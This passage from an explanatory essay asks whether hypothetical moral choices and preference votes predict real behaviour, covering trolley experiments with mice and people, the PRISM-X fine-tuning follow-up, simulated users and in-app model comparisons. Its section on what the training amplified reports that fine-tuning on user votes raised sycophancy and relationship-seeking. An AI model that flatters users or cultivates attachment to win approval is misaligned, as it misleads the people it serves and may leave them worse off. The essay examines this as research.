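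The purchase figures are hypothetical, though, because nobody in the surveys could buy either car. The study shows that the two kinds of survey answer differ, but not which predicts sales.

### One mouse or five

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared an imagined moral choice with a real one. Students entered a room one at a time and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The researchers told each student that a painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, and the researchers explained this immediately afterwards.

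Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button to redirect the harm. Of another 83 students who read a description of the same situation, 34% said they would not press it, about twice the share.

All the students had also judged ten written dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save several. These judgments predicted what students said about the imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship. For the real cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could be chance. But students who had approved of such sacrifices had less doubt about their decision in the laboratory and felt less uncomfortable.

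Afterwards, students said they had been 55% certain, on average, that the shock wouldn't come. Excluding the most sceptical students didn't change the results. Most students reported strong discomfort, so the choice evidently felt real enough to trouble them.

Four groups of critics replied. Evans and Brandt made the most damaging point, that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show a significant difference between the groups. When they tested the difference directly, it was not statistically significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted this and acknowledged that their study was too small for that test. They maintained that it was large enough to show that written dilemmas did little to predict the real choice.

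The two groups also answered the mouse dilemma at different times. Students in the imaginary group answered it just after the ten written dilemmas, while those in the real group went to the laboratory one to two weeks later. People's answers change over such a period even when all the questions are hypothetical, and students in the imaginary group who had just approved of several sacrifices may have wanted to stay consistent. The delay could therefore explain part of the difference in how well the written answers predicted each group's choices.

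Two other replies questioned what the experiment was for. Plunkett and Greene argued that researchers use such dilemmas to study how people think, by changing the details and seeing how answers shift, so the dilemmas don't need to predict what each person will do. Białek and colleagues pointed out that few people face such a choice but everyone judges those who do. This second argument applies well to AI, because most people will never program a car or an assistant but will judge what it does.

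In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford noted that they had run real-life trolley problems before, some of which decided how charities distributed meals to children. More recently, *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* offers a simpler explanation for the gap between 34% and 16%. Students may have been more willing to press a button in the laboratory than on paper, without any change in their moral reasoning.

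### Later tests with people and money

Bostyn's group has since replaced the mice with human volunteers. In the first version, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), 438 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person instead. The expanded version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794 participants and reports that answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted the real decisions. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

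Participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third reversed their decision, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second. This is compatible with two-thirds of people repeating their choice, because if 80% of people redirect the shock each time and their two decisions are unrelated, 32% will switch. Since even a choice with real pain was a poor predictor of the next one, there is little reason to expect a hypothetical answer to do much better.

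In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) brought back 301 people who had answered life-and-death trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier and had them decide which strangers would lose a $1 bonus. In each of 15 scenarios, a trolley was headed for some number of bonuses, and the participant could divert it towards a different number. People who had always minimised deaths in the earlier dilemmas were more likely to minimise lost bonuses, and those who had let more people die by doing nothing were more likely to let more bonuses be lost. The evidence for a similar link was weaker among people who had actively increased the number of deaths.

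The link held over four years and when the stakes changed from lives to dollars, which is some evidence in favour of hypothetical dilemmas. But most participants always chose the option that destroyed fewer bonuses, and a dollar is a small stake. Together with the shock experiments, the result suggests that imagined moral choices can help predict a group's real tendencies, but not what a particular person will do.

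### PRISM participants two years later

Researchers can test whether an AI assistant trained on people's earlier choices pleases the same people later. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, to talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which.

All four were versions of Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published. The first was the original. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) the second on the pooled PRISM ratings so that it became more likely to produce the kind of response participants had preferred. The third had the same training but also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it used when that person returned. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant.

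Participants held conversations on four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They picked a favourite among the four opening responses, chatted with each model for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the models. They also named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, between $0 and $10, though nobody had to pay.

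| Model | Favourite opening response | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | Weekly price, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Choices made in 2023 predicted what people liked in 2025, including on emotional wellbeing, which the first study hadn't covered. This is better evidence than most methods in this field can provide. But the outcome was another set of blind ratings, so the result doesn't show whether choices also predict purchases or long-term use.

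The personal code added only 1.5 rating points, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models in the final rankings could have been due to chance. This may be because people mostly want the same things from an assistant. Another possibility, suggested by Kirk and colleagues, is that returning participants raised similar subjects in a similar style, so the pooled model had already learned how to answer people like them. The poor result for written descriptions applies to small models with simple instructions, and much of it was due to shorter responses.

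The measures also gave different results. Ratings and prices identified the same favourite model 72% of the time. Participants' behaviour during the conversations, such as which model they talked to first and how much they wrote to it, matched their explicit preferences only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among four models. This behaviour isn't a reliable measure of what people prefer, because someone might write more to a model either because they enjoy it or because they have to keep correcting it.

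### What the training amplified

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (such as claiming shared experiences or acting like a friend) by 0.63 points, and specific, tailored content by 0.46 points.

With length held constant, participants' ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, 1.1 higher for relationship-seeking and 4.9 higher for specificity. Multiplying these figures by the changes from fine-tuning shows roughly how much each trait mattered. The fine-tuned models led the other two by seven points on average, of which sycophancy and relationship-seeking together accounted for about two and specificity for about another two. People were therefore voting for more than flattery, but a developer who trains on such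 votes will get some flattery along with the useful detail.

If raters reward flattery again in the next round, the next model may flatter more, and the effect could compound. Within the conversations, flattery from either the model or the user predicted slightly more flattery from the other in the next turn. Kirk and colleagues cite emerging evidence that sycophantic AI makes people less considerate of others and that repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI can create emotional attachment. Their own experiment lasted under an hour on average, so it couldn't show whether the favourite models harmed anyone.

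Participants had clearer views on which methods were acceptable. On a 100-point scale, they rated personalisation based on preferences they had deliberately given at 74 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits. A game that infers players' values without their knowledge might therefore predict their choices well but still be unacceptable to them.

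### Could simulated users replace the participants?

Companies would save a lot of money if a language model could stand in for human participants. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant from the profile that person had provided in the first study. Across all conversations, the simulated users ranked the four models almost exactly as people did, with correlations of at least 0.98.

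Simulated users predicted individual preferences badly. Those that read a participant's real conversations picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, and those that held their own conversations did so 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. As a benchmark, the researchers checked how consistent participants were themselves. The ratings and ranking each person gave minutes apart in the same session had the same favourite 69% of the time.

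When simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the first-listed model highest 45% of the time, whichever model it was. Unlike real participants, they rarely raised subjects such as abortion or immigration. Newer simulators may be better than GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a near-perfect overall ranking can evidently hide many errors about individuals.

### Comparisons in the middle of ordinary use

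Another way to bring choices closer to real behaviour is to collect them while people are doing something else. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) is a leaderboard that draws on the company's own chat application, where registered users can talk to many models and switch between them freely. The application occasionally offers a comparison, which users can decline before seeing the responses. If they accept, two responses to their latest message appear side by side without the models' names, one from the model they were using and one from another. They can prefer either, or call both good or both bad. The application then reveals the names, continues the conversation with the winning response and suggests switching to the model that wrote it.

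People compare answers to questions they really had, which removes one artificial element of a game. Their vote also has a small consequence, since the winning response becomes part of their conversation. Recording whether people then accept the suggestion to switch would directly test whether a vote predicts use.

The models people vote for can differ from the ones they use most. When the leaderboard opened in September 2025, GPT-5 Chat ranked first, but the most used model in the application was GPT-4.1, which ranked joint third. Habit may explain part of this difference, and GPT-4.1 had also been available for longer.

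Length had a large effect here too. A response 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, or very roughly 1,500 words, won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. In the original PRISM study, people preferred longer replies when the difference was a few dozen words. This result suggests that the preference extends to much larger differences, although better models may also write more. Scale AI adjusts its rankings for length, formatting and loading time.

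Almost 89% of the users have a college degree and their median age is 31, so they are not a cross-section of the public. About 60% have taken part in three comparisons or fewer, too few to learn much about any one person.

### After the vote

Users' votes can fail to reflect how waiting time affects their use of an assistant. Scale AI found that people slightly preferred slower responses, and suggested as one possible explanation that they take a wait as a sign of careful thinking. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no detectable increase in votes for slower answers when users watched them being written, but long waits made users less likely to keep asking questions. A developer who looked only at votes would see no reason to make the assistant faster, and could lose users.

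People can also be satisfied with a response that will let them down. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with hallucinations (answers the AI had made up) and least with refusals. Explaining a refusal made it considerably more satisfying, but average satisfaction across all responses was still slightly lower than when the AI never refused. Somebody who acts on a made-up answer about medication could be much worse off than somebody who gets no answer, and an immediate rating cannot reflect that.

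Researchers can ask about regret directly. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people prepared and analysed data with guidance attributed to an AI, an expert, a group of analysts or no specific source. Those with AI guidance later reported more regret about relying on it (median score 5) than those with expert or group guidance (2 each) or unattributed guidance (3.5). The source affected regret, so regret doesn't only reflect how well things turned out. People may blame themselves more for trusting a machine than for trusting an expert.

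None of these three studies follows the same people from a choice between two responses to its outcome weeks later. Developers most need that comparison. A study could make it by recording which response each person picks, letting them act on it, and asking a month later whether they would pick it again.

### Can behaviour validate a moral preference?

Even with perfect data on later behaviour, one could object that behaviour can't show that a moral preference is correct. A moral preference is about what ought to happen, while behaviour shows what people do under the influence of fear, habit and self-interest. Even if nobody bought the car that minimises deaths, people could still be right and sincere in calling it more moral. A driver's reaction in a crash is a particularly poor standard for a car, because engineers can program the car in advance to do what people would want after calm thought.

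The objection is right about correctness, but researchers who use a preference to design an assistant also make claims they can test. One is that people will accept the design. If a game finds that most people want warnings before risky advice, then most people who can switch the warnings off should leave them on. Another is that the preference is consistent, so it should survive changes that the person considers irrelevant, such as which side of the screen the response appears on. The preference for high-status characters found in the Moral Machine did badly on a test of this kind, since players dropped it when they could set the rule themselves.

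The third testable claim is endorsement on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which people, looking back, still support how things went. It notes that people may come to regret something they found satisfying or approve of something they found hard. The definition requires a date for looking back, because on the third day of a fast a person may resent the assistant for helping but be glad of it a month later. The paper uses a single date for simplicity and acknowledges that a researcher could instead require approval over a whole period.

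Asking people to look back also has a weakness, because the assistant may have changed the person who is judging it. Someone who has spent a year with a flattering assistant may sincerely approve of flattery. This definition would count their approval as reflective endorsement, even though the flattery may have produced it. Researchers can ask people beforehand what would count as a good result, which gives a second standard, and compare them with people who used a different assistant to see how far their standards moved.

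A researcher could test this for warnings by having people choose between responses in a game, then randomly assigning them to an assistant that warns or one that doesn't, and letting them try the other after a month. If people who picked warnings in the game were no more likely than others to keep the assistant that warns, the game would have failed to predict use, even if players reliably repeated their choices. If they kept it but said they wished it would stop warning them, the game would have predicted use but not approval.
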